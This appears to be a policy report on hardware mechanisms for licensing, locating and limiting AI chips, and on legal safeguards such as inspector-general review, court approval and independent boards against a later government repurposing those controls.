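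A designer can stop later governments from changing the rule through an update by building it into read-only code, fuses or circuits, but then no update can repair it either. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who disturb a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a firmware signature, so that it accepts unsigned firmware. If the read-only start-up code lacks a defence against this, every chip already sold has the weakness permanently.

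Guaranteeing permission in hardware is also harder than guaranteeing a ban, because any single component can block a computation that the others allow. Even if the guarantee processor had an unalterable instruction to let small jobs through, new GPU firmware could make them extremely slow. To prevent that, the owner would need to be able to reinstall an older version of the GPU firmware, which rollback protection blocks.

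In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple ask for hardware that outsiders can audit and firmware that engineers can update after the sale. Both requests are reasonable, but an audit covers only the version the auditors saw, not later updates.

### A chip that falls back instead of stopping

A baseline ruleset is a set of uses that the chip always allows, even when its licence or firmware has expired. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. Their main version allows any computation on a small enough cluster, a group of chips linked to work on one task. They argue that restricting very small amounts of computing is mostly futile because bad actors can always get that much elsewhere.

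Take the earlier data centre with 10,000 chips, whose 90-day licences run out after the regulator refuses to renew them. Assume that the baseline allows clusters of up to 64 chips, a number invented for this example. Using Petrie and Aarne's method for forming clusters, the fallback could work like this:

1. On day 90 the licences expire, and the guarantee processors close the encrypted links between the chips.
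2. The owner submits a plan that lists which chips will exchange data.
3. Each guarantee processor checks that its cluster has no more than 64 chips and that its connection to the outside is slow enough.
4. Each processor creates a fresh encryption key and sends it only to the other chips in its cluster. Chips elsewhere cannot read the cluster's data.
5. The owner restarts work on 156 clusters of 64 chips, with 16 chips left over for a smaller one.

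The table compares this with the two harsher outcomes described earlier. It assumes that a job's speed depends only on the number and speed of its chips.

| After the licences lapse | Chips halt | Chips slow to 1% | Chips fall back to clusters of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering users with a finished model that fits on 64 chips | Stops | Falls to 1% of capacity | Continues at nearly full capacity |
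| A training run that took 30 days on all 10,000 chips | Stops | Takes about 8 years | Takes about 13 years on one cluster |

If a licence were refused, the fallback would protect a hospital or bank that runs finished models. It would do much less for a developer of large models, because the developer could keep serving its customers but could not train a competitive successor. Refusing a licence would therefore remain a powerful threat for a government that wanted to punish such a developer.

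The cluster size and the speed limit on outside connections are both hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne point out that a generous baseline leaves little for licences to control, while a very low one is almost the same as none. The speed limit is needed because an owner could otherwise join many small clusters into a large one. Clusters that train a model together have to exchange updates about as large as the model. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about 4.4 hours. If researchers later found a way to cut the traffic a hundredfold, it would take under three minutes, and nobody could tighten the limit on chips already sold.

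The method for forming clusters could also bring back discretion. In one version, each guarantee processor requests permission to connect from an outside system, so whoever runs that system could refuse. In the other, the processor looks up the other chips' public keys in a table stored on the device. A baseline meant to bind a government would need the second version and a way to add the keys of replacement chips.

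Petrie and colleagues also suggest letting authorities sign certain workloads as permanently safe, such as running a specific model with specific safeguards. If they signed the most popular models, most chips that only run finished models could do without a licence. But people may discover a model's dangers long after its release, and nobody could then withdraw the approval. A later government could also decline to approve new models, so the protection would slowly go out of date.

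*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) opposes full shutdown for a different reason: it disrupts other work on the same system. The paper proposes hardware that can slow AI work by degrees. This would disrupt other work less, but it would not protect an owner unless the hardware also fixed a minimum speed. Small slowdowns might also be harder to notice and challenge than a complete stop.

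### Location checks that cannot pick out one owner

In a location check that identifies each chip, a landmark's operator can ignore a disfavoured customer. An anonymous check reverses the roles:

1. The chip sends the landmark server a random number without identifying itself, and starts its own clock.
2. The server signs the number and returns it.
3. The chip checks the signature and works out its maximum distance from the delay.
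4. If an official asks, the chip signs a statement that it is in an allowed area, without revealing the distance.

The operator learns less and cannot use a device number to decide whom to answer. In exchange, officials have to trust the chip's clock and firmware instead of the server's measurement.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the authority could defeat the scheme simply by answering only the chips that identify themselves. An internet message also has a return address, which may reveal the data centre it came from. The owner could hide this by sending messages through a relay, but a detour that added 2 ms to the round trip would loosen the distance limit by 200 km. If a landmark has only one large data centre nearby, the landmark's operator can single out that centre's owner by switching off the landmark's server. New firmware could also add the device number to every message.

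If chips accept replies from landmarks run by several states, no single state can disable them by staying silent. But any one of those states could secretly put a second server with the same signing key in a restricted country, and smuggled chips nearby would pass the check. A compromise would be to require timely replies from two of five states. Two states would then have to cheat together to hide a chip, and four would have to withhold replies to disable one.

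Each state would also need servers close to the chips to serve as landmarks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) located one cloud GPU to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, but another only to within 298 km where the nearest honest landmark was farther away. The method recognises a chip by its physical characteristics and does not depend on Nvidia's keys, which would reduce the manufacturer's power over location checks. However, it is designed for operators who cooperate, and it identifies the chip, so the chip is not anonymous.

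### Rules that limit later rules

A chip could also reject certain updates no matter how many keyholders had signed them. This is fairly easy when the rule is a numerical limit. A designer could store the permitted cluster size in fuses that only allow it to increase, and a fixed circuit could enforce the limit. Engineers call a one-way rule like this a ratchet, and rollback protection already uses one for firmware versions.

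Broader promises, such as one that no future rule will favour or harm a particular state, are much harder to build into the hardware. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, it is difficult to express this promise precisely enough for a chip to check. For example, a limit on one type of chip can look neutral even if one country owns most of those chips. The paper concludes that rules about future rules may not be technically feasible.

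It proposes making updates voluntary as a simpler ratchet. Owners would install only the updates they considered worthwhile, so nobody could impose a reporting duty or licence check on an existing chip. But nobody could force owners to fix security flaws either, or add a restriction if researchers discovered a new danger. An export bureau would probably reject this, as it would an owner's veto over firmware.

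The report also considers starting with very strict rules, perhaps after a serious AI accident, and allowing them only to loosen. The people who approve exceptions would then have a great deal of power. A government could exempt its allies' workloads and leave its critics under the original ban without tightening any rule.

Petrie and colleagues describe another option, in which an owner could commit its own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period and be unable to withdraw early. Other parties could verify the commitment but would not gain lasting power to write rules for the owner's chips. The weakness is that the owner can let the commitment lapse, though it could promise to renew well before the end so that others would have some warning if it did not.

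### Logs and open designs

Public logs and open designs mostly make misuse visible. A signature log is a public list. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can secretly remove them. Web browsers already use such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. An AI chip could likewise reject any update or licence without proof of a log entry. Five keyholders could then not approve special firmware for one customer in complete secrecy. They could still sign an update that removed the log requirement, but that update would also have to appear in the log.

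The log would be less useful against a refused licence, because a refusal produces no signature. Outsiders could notice that an owner's renewals had stopped only if the entries identified the owner or its chips, which would also let competitors see how many chips each company runs. If the entries instead contained only hashes of the licences, the owner could prove that it used to receive them, but the public would see very little.

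A compulsory log would also help states prove to each other that they have not licensed a particular chip, since the chip would reject any licence missing from the log. Everyone would have to trust that the chip really does this, and outside observers would need to compare copies of the log in case its operator showed different versions to different people.

Open designs let outsiders look for hidden functions before they buy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. It suggests that designers justify each choice in detail to the other parties, which would make such weaknesses harder to hide. A small guarantee processor is better suited to an open design than a whole GPU, because Nvidia could publish the processor's design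 without revealing the rest of the chip. Enclosure designs are harder to publish, since their makers often rely partly on secrecy to keep attackers out.

Outsiders also have to confirm that the factory built the published design. They can take random chips, scan their circuits and compare the two. The report suggests testing about one device in 1,000. If a government had altered *n* chips, the chance of testing at least one of them would be

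1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of detection is about 63% if 1,000 chips are altered but only 10% if 100 are, so a small batch meant for one customer would probably get through. Assigning chips to customers at random would make it hard to deliver that batch to its target. It would not stop a targeted firmware update, because the update can recognise the target's device identities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved research problem.

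### How mature these limits are in 2026

| Limit | Effect on a later government | Could new firmware undo it? | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate device that only reports | Binds whoever controls the device, but not Nvidia | Nvidia could add a stop function to the AI chip | Prototype that measures power use |
| Baseline ruleset | Binds, if fixed in hardware | Yes, unless the GPU's own firmware is also limited | Proposal |
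| Anonymous location checks | Make it harder to target one owner | Yes | Proposal, though ordinary delay checks work in trials |
| Landmarks run by several states | Bind any one state | Yes, by changing the list of trusted landmarks | Proposal that depends more on diplomacy than on new technology |
| Ratchet on a number | Binds | No, if fuses and fixed circuits enforce it | Chips already do this for firmware versions |
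| General rules about future rules | Would bind | Depends on where they are stored | Unsolved |
| Signature log | Makes signed acts visible | Yes, but the log would show the update | In use for website certificates |
| Open design | Makes hidden functions easier to find | Yes, if the new firmware is not open too | Open security blocks exist, but checking finished chips is still research |

Measures that report on chips are closer to use than measures that would restrain a government. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce delay-based location checks within about a year, using existing technology. By contrast, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests adding a baseline ruleset later, because it would probably be very difficult to include in early versions. That order is risky because a later government would have to agree to limit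 a power it already had.

The flexHEG proposal expresses confidence that some version of its design is feasible, but several parts remain unresolved. Petrie and Aarne think that state-backed attackers could probably break the best current enclosures. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a prototype tested in realistic conditions and leave full development to industry. They doubt that companies would build the technology in time on their own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites an estimate that flexHEG might still need "several years" of development.

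Even after the design is finished, replacing existing chips would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, flexHEG chips would replace the older ones in that work between late 2030 and late 2034. Even the earlier date is well after the next president takes office.

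## Would inspector-general review and other legal checks hold?

Until hardware limits are available, only the law can restrain a later government. One option is regular review by an inspector general, an official who works inside a government department and investigates it. Congress has ordered such reviews of surveillance powers and could require them for chip attestation too. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless use of chip mechanisms could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. They call for guardrails on how third parties get information from chips and act on it.

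### What an inspector general can do

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after the Watergate scandal had forced President Nixon to resign. In the large departments, the president appoints the inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice. The Act gives inspectors general broad powers to find things out:

- They can see the department's records. The FBI began withholding some files from the Justice Department's inspector general in 2010, and Congress strengthened the right of access in 2016 to end the dispute.
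- They can subpoena documents from outsiders, so an inspector general at Commerce could demand signing records from Nvidia.
- They report to Congress twice a year. If they report a flagrant abuse to the head of the department, the head must pass the report to Congress within seven days.

None of this lets an inspector general stop an official from acting. An inspector general who learned that the export bureau was about to refuse to renew a licence to punish a critic could warn the Secretary and Congress, but could not order the renewal. The Secretary could not make the inspector general a keyholder in a k-of-n scheme either, because the Act bars department heads from transferring operating duties to inspectors general. The bar makes sense, since an inspector general who had helped approve licences could hardly review them impartially.

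The Commerce Secretary has no power to forbid an inspector general's investigation, but the heads of some other departments, including Defense and Justice, can halt inquiries into certain sensitive matters. If Commerce gave its record of chip locations to one of those departments, reviewers might not be able to find out what happened to the data there.

The Commerce inspector general's office already has a general duty to audit the department. The department spends about $11 billion a year on work that includes the census and weather forecasting, according to the office's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026). The office chooses audits based on factors such as the risks in each programme, requests from Congress and legal requirements, according to its budget request (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2026). A review of chip keys would have to compete with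 other audits unless Congress required it. The US House of Representatives amendment of June 2026 does not require one.

### What a useful review would examine

| Records | What the reviewer would check | Possible sign of repurposing |
|---|---|---|
| Signature logs | Whether every signed update or licence has a recorded request and reason | Firmware that treats particular chips or customers differently |
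| Refused and delayed licences | Whether similar owners got similar treatment | A refusal soon after a public quarrel, or a renewal soon after a concession |
| Requests for location and ownership data | Who asked, why, and how many chips the answer covered | Bulk requests, or one official who receives all the answers |
| Changes of purpose | New rules, licence conditions and legal opinions since the last review | A use that Congress never discussed |

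No government licence-signing key exists yet, so an early review would mostly cover data requests and the firmware behind location checks. Nvidia would hold some of the evidence, and the reviewers would need engineers who could tell a security fix from a hidden restriction.

Random sampling works better against routine misuse than against a single vendetta. Suppose officials search the chip record 5,000 times a year and the reviewer examines 300 searches at random, or 6%. If *n* of the searches were improper, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

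1 − 0.94ⁿ.

With 50 improper searches, the reviewer would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. With five, all aimed at the same company, the chance falls to 27%. A reviewer should therefore read every refused licence and every condition that applies to only one company, and sample the rest. Refusals should be few enough to read in full even if the bureau issues hundreds of thousands of automatic renewals.

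Congress should also fix the dates of the reviews, so that the reviewer can begin without anyone's permission and outsiders can tell when a report is missing. A public summary could give the number of refusals and the number of data requests from each agency, without naming any chip owner. The public could then question a change such as a rise in an intelligence agency's requests from ten to 10,000 in a year.

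Even a review done on schedule would come too late for some owners. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, the regulator refuses renewal on day 80 and the chips stop on day 90. A reviewer who examined the bureau's decisions every six months might not open the file until day 180, and would then need time to investigate and write a report.

### National security letters

The best precedent is the Justice Department inspector general's March 2007 report on national security letters, which let the FBI demand phone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made the letters much easier to issue. The FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000 and more than 143,000 from 2003 to 2005. When Congress renewed the Act in 2006, it ordered the inspector general to audit the FBI's use of the letters.

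The inspectors read 77 case files containing 293 letters at four FBI field offices. In 17 of the files, they found 22 possible violations that the FBI had not reported. The FBI had identified only 26 possible violations across the whole bureau in the three years, so it was probably missing most violations.

They also found 739 "exigent letters", in which FBI staff asked phone companies for records immediately and often promised that a subpoena would follow. In many cases nobody had requested a subpoena, and some letters did not concern an emergency. The FBI stopped using them that month.

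This success depended on the inspectors' right to read the files. FBI officials had been giving Congress figures from a database that left out many letters, so lawmakers could not have discovered the problem from those figures. A tamper-evident log of signatures would make such undercounting harder.

But the review was slow, and the earliest letters it covered were about four years old when the inspector general published it. It also dealt mainly with carelessness. The inspectors found no sign of criminal misconduct, and the FBI's leaders accepted the findings and changed their procedures. An administration that had deliberately repurposed the chip system might instead try to remove the inspector general.

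### The dismissals of January 2025

President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, four days after his inauguration, including all but two of those at cabinet agencies. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities".

The law lets a president remove an inspector general, but he must tell Congress at least 30 days in advance and give reasons specific to the case. Eight of the inspectors general Trump removed said in a complaint filed on 12 February that he had done neither. None of the eight had worked at Commerce.

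Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September, 243 days after the dismissals. "President Trump violated the IGA," she wrote, referring to the 1978 Act. "That much is obvious" (both quoted in a wire report by Spector). But she refused to reinstate the officials. Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that she did not consider losing 30 days of work an irreparable harm, which such an order requires. Even if she had reinstated them, the president could have sent Congress the notice and lawfully removed them a month later.

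The officials are also seeking back pay, and that claim is unresolved. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Reyes paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on a related dispute about the president's power to remove officials. The case resumed in July 2026, when she told both sides to prepare their requests for a final judgment. By then, almost 18 months after the dismissals, no court had ordered a remedy for the officials.

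Between March and May 2025, before the court ruled, Trump nominated inspectors general for four of the eight agencies in the lawsuit. He chose Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, for the Labor Department. A president who wanted to avoid scrutiny of the chip system could similarly appoint an ally as inspector general who published every required report but asked few hard questions.

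The 30-day notice rule did not protect inspectors general because it only delays their removal. If Congress required the export bureau to give 30 days' notice before refusing an operating licence, the result would probably be the same. If the bureau skipped the notice, an owner who won in court might get another 30 days of computing and then lose the licence anyway.

### The vacancy at Commerce

The Commerce Department's inspector general would review the chip system, but in September 2026 the department had no confirmed inspector general. In July, the department's *Duane Townsend* page described Townsend as "Performing the Duties of Inspector General". The *Inspector General* entry in GAO's vacancies database lists two earlier acting holders, Roderick Anderson and Jill Baisinger, and a nominee, Lisa Re, whose nomination failed.

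Townsend's unusual title stems from a 1998 law on vacancies, which normally lets an acting official serve for 210 days, or 300 if the post is empty around the start of a new presidency. The limit is longer while the Senate considers a nominee. Townsend signed a memorandum as acting inspector general on 1 December 2025, after his time had run out. GAO reported this to the president 290 days later, on 17 September 2026, in *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*. By then nobody was using the acting title, so GAO found no continuing violation.

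A department can probably delegate many or all of a vacant office's duties to another employee without naming an acting official, unless a law says that the absent officer must perform them (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Some courts have rejected this when the employee ends up doing everything an acting official would do. Delegation might therefore let Commerce go without a confirmed inspector general for a long time.

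The office can still carry out audits, and the law gives it some protection from a political takeover. Only the inspector general's first assistant or another eligible inspector-general official can become acting head, so a president cannot give that title to a White House aide. But an acting head who wants the permanent job needs the president's nomination, which gives them a reason not to accuse the administration of misusing chip data.

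### Other legal checks

Congress could also add checks that apply before anyone loses a licence or hands over data. The table shows when each check would apply and whether a president could disable it without help from Congress or the courts.

| Check | Before or after the harm? | Could the president disable it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector-general review | After | Largely, by replacing the inspector general |
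| Purpose limits in statute | Before, if officials obey; otherwise after | He cannot repeal them, but his lawyers can reinterpret them |
| Sunset date | Before any use that follows the date | Only if another law gives him the same power |
| Notice to Congress | Before, if officials give it | He can fail to give it, and the courts may offer little remedy |
| Prior court approval | Before | Not lawfully, though he might act in secret without it |
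| Right to sue | Usually after, unless a judge acts quickly | No |
| Independent board in the executive branch | Before or after, depending on its powers | Largely, by removing its members |
| Audit by GAO | After | No, though departments can delay giving it records |

### Purpose limits and sunset dates

A purpose limit is a law that lists what officials may do with a power or a set of data. Congress could allow searches of the chip record only to investigate diversion, and require each request to name the chips, the suspected offence and the investigator. As in the tax-address case, these conditions might not prevent misuse, but they would give the courts a rule to enforce afterwards. The limit would have to apply to the data and the keys no matter who held them or which law officials relied on.

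Congress could also impose duties on Nvidia. For example, it could require the company to get a court order before signing firmware that restricts a named customer, and let the customer sue for damages if the company signed without one. A president who pressed Nvidia to sign without an order would be asking it to break the law. This would help a company that wanted to refuse, but Congress can forgive a breach later. In 2008 it gave legal immunity to phone companies accused of helping the government wiretap without warrants.

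A sunset date makes a power expire unless Congress passes a new law to renew it. Its main advantage is that the president can't use his veto to keep the power past that date. A majority in either chamber can let the power expire by not voting to renew it.

The June amendment sets no end date for Commerce's powers, but some of the reporting duties would expire. If the amendment became law on 1 January 2027, the last required report to Congress on further chip mechanisms would be due on 1 January 2032. Commerce could still keep its record of chips and demand data for it after that. The reports would mostly cover the cost, security and effectiveness of each mechanism, and would not have to include how often officials searched the record or for whom.

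Export controls have also outlasted their expiry date before. The Export Administration Act lapsed in August 2001, but presidents kept its regulations in force by declaring a national emergency under another law and renewing it every year until Congress passed the current statute in 2018. Most of Congress wanted the controls to continue, so this was hardly a seizure of power. But it means that a sunset clause for chip controls would have to explicitly rule out using other laws to extend them.

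A legal expiry date also would not remove a licence check that Nvidia had already shipped in its chips. Congress could require Nvidia to remove the check by that date, and an outside auditor could confirm that it had.

### Notice to Congress

The June amendment requires advance notice to Congress only when the Secretary wants to waive the chip-security requirements. He must write to three committees at least 30 days beforehand and include a detailed quantitative analysis. The amendment imposes no similar duty when Commerce demands stricter checks from one company than from its rivals, which is the more worrying case for someone who fears repurposing.

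Congress could easily write a notice duty for that case. It would help restrain officials who care about their relations with the committees, because lawmakers who hear of a plan early can ask questions, hold a hearing or threaten the department's budget. It would do much less to restrain a president who ignored it, as Trump ignored the notice rule for inspectors general. The public would also learn of a notice only if someone were allowed to talk about it, and the amendment lets Commerce put parts of its reports in a classified annex.

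### Approval by a court

A stronger rule would require officials to get a judge's approval before they single out a customer. The closest model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to rule on requests to wiretap suspected foreign agents. The court usually hears only the government's side and rarely refuses a request, although its judges often require changes before approving one.

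One-sided hearings depend on officials telling the judge the truth. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four applications. A chip owner already knows it needs a licence, so there is usually less need for secrecy than with a wiretap, and the judge could normally hear both sides.

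A president can also bypass the court. In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without the court's approval, and the public did not find out until December 2005. Phone companies were technically able to cooperate without a court order, but designers could make a chip reject any restriction that lacked the court's signature. Nobody has tested such an arrangement, and judges might not want to vouch for code they cannot evaluate.

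A required signature would not help an owner whose licence the bureau refused to renew. To cover refusals, Congress would have to require the bureau to keep renewing until a judge allows it to stop. In the example of 10,000 chips, if officials objected to the owner on day 80, they would have to apply to a court and issue another 90-day licence in the meantime. The chips could then run until day 180, giving the judge 100 days to decide.

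A smuggler would get the same 100 days, so Congress might want an exception for emergencies. Wiretap law lets officials start immediately in an emergency if they apply to the court within seven days. A president who wanted to misuse the system would be tempted to call every case an emergency, but he would still have to defend that claim to a judge within a week.

The bureau could also disobey a legal default and let the licences lapse. The default would be more reliable if a small group of other keyholders could renew licences on unchanged terms without the bureau.

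### The right to sue

One paragraph of the June amendment applies the 2018 law's exemption from most court review to decisions under the Chip Security Act. Congress could let companies challenge those decisions by deleting the reference to the exemption. It would need a separate change to let them challenge licence conditions that Commerce imposed under the 2018 law itself.

To sue, a company must also know that officials have searched its data. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to. A cloud company that suspected an intelligence agency of reading its chip data would have the same problem. A right to sue over data therefore needs a rule requiring officials to tell the company about a search, at once or after a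 fixed delay.

Two removal disputes show how much the wording of a protection can affect the remedy. The inspectors general had a right to notice, and Reyes would not reinstate them. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was protected by a law that let the president remove her only for cause. When Trump tried to dismiss her in August 2025, a court ordered that she stay in office while she fought the case. The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four on 29 June 2026, according to Ballotpedia. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed*, describes the ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case.

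By analogy, a law would protect chip owners better if it listed the permitted grounds for refusing a licence and guaranteed a hearing before any refusal. A judge could then check whether the grounds existed and keep the licence in force until the owner had responded. The analogy is loose, because the Federal Reserve has a special history and an operating licence is not a public office. Courts also hesitate to treat lost income as irreparable harm, though some do when the law provides no way to recover the money from the government.

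### Independent boards after *Trump v. Slaughter*

An independent board with members from both parties could review the chip system more often than an inspector general would. The United States already had such a board for surveillance, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. One party can hold at most three of its five seats, and it can read classified files. In 2014 it concluded that the government's bulk collection of phone records lacked a sound legal basis, and Congress ended the programme the following year.

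In late January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. One seat was already vacant, so only one member remained, and the board needs three to act. A federal judge ruled in May that the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the case. As with the inspectors general, the president had disabled the reviewer within days, well before any court ruled.

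The Supreme Court then made such removals much harder to challenge. Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, although federal law allowed their removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on the same day as Cook's case, the Court held 6–3 that this limit on removal is unconstitutional.

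Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove executive officials at will because the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who remains responsible for how officials use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes the underlying idea as unity, which Congress would destroy by giving part of that power to officials the president could not dismiss. The majority overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected members of the same commission from such removal.

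This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an independent American body to hold the licence-signing key. Granting and refusing licences under an export law is almost certainly executive power. Congress could still create a licensing commission whose members come from both parties and serve long terms, but a new president could dismiss them all on his first day. If five of the seven keyholders were commissioners, he could replace any who refused to sign.

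The decision leaves more room for a body that only reviews. The majority accepted that an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not follow the rule, and it left open questions about the Federal Reserve and some specialised courts. A board that read signature logs and published its findings, but could not issue orders or block licences, might be exempt. The government could reply that investigating executive officials is executive work. The 30-day notice rule for inspectors general is a separate question, because it delays removal without limiting the grounds for it.

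### A reviewer outside the executive branch

Congress could avoid part of this problem by giving the review to GAO, its own audit agency. The president appoints GAO's head from a congressional commission's recommendations, but only Congress can remove that person. A president therefore could not fire the reviewer after a critical report. GAO is also familiar with the export bureau because it has audited the bureau's workforce planning.

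That independence means GAO could never hold a signing key or veto a refusal. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official whom it can remove. GAO also depends on others to act on its findings. It reported the misuse of the acting title at Commerce in a letter to the president whose department had broken the rule.

A president could still tell Commerce to withhold records. GAO can sue for them, but a lawsuit could easily outlast several 90-day licences. Congress could reduce the delay by requiring Nvidia and every other keyholder to send signature logs and records of refusals directly to GAO as soon as they create them, so GAO would already hold much of the evidence when an owner complained.
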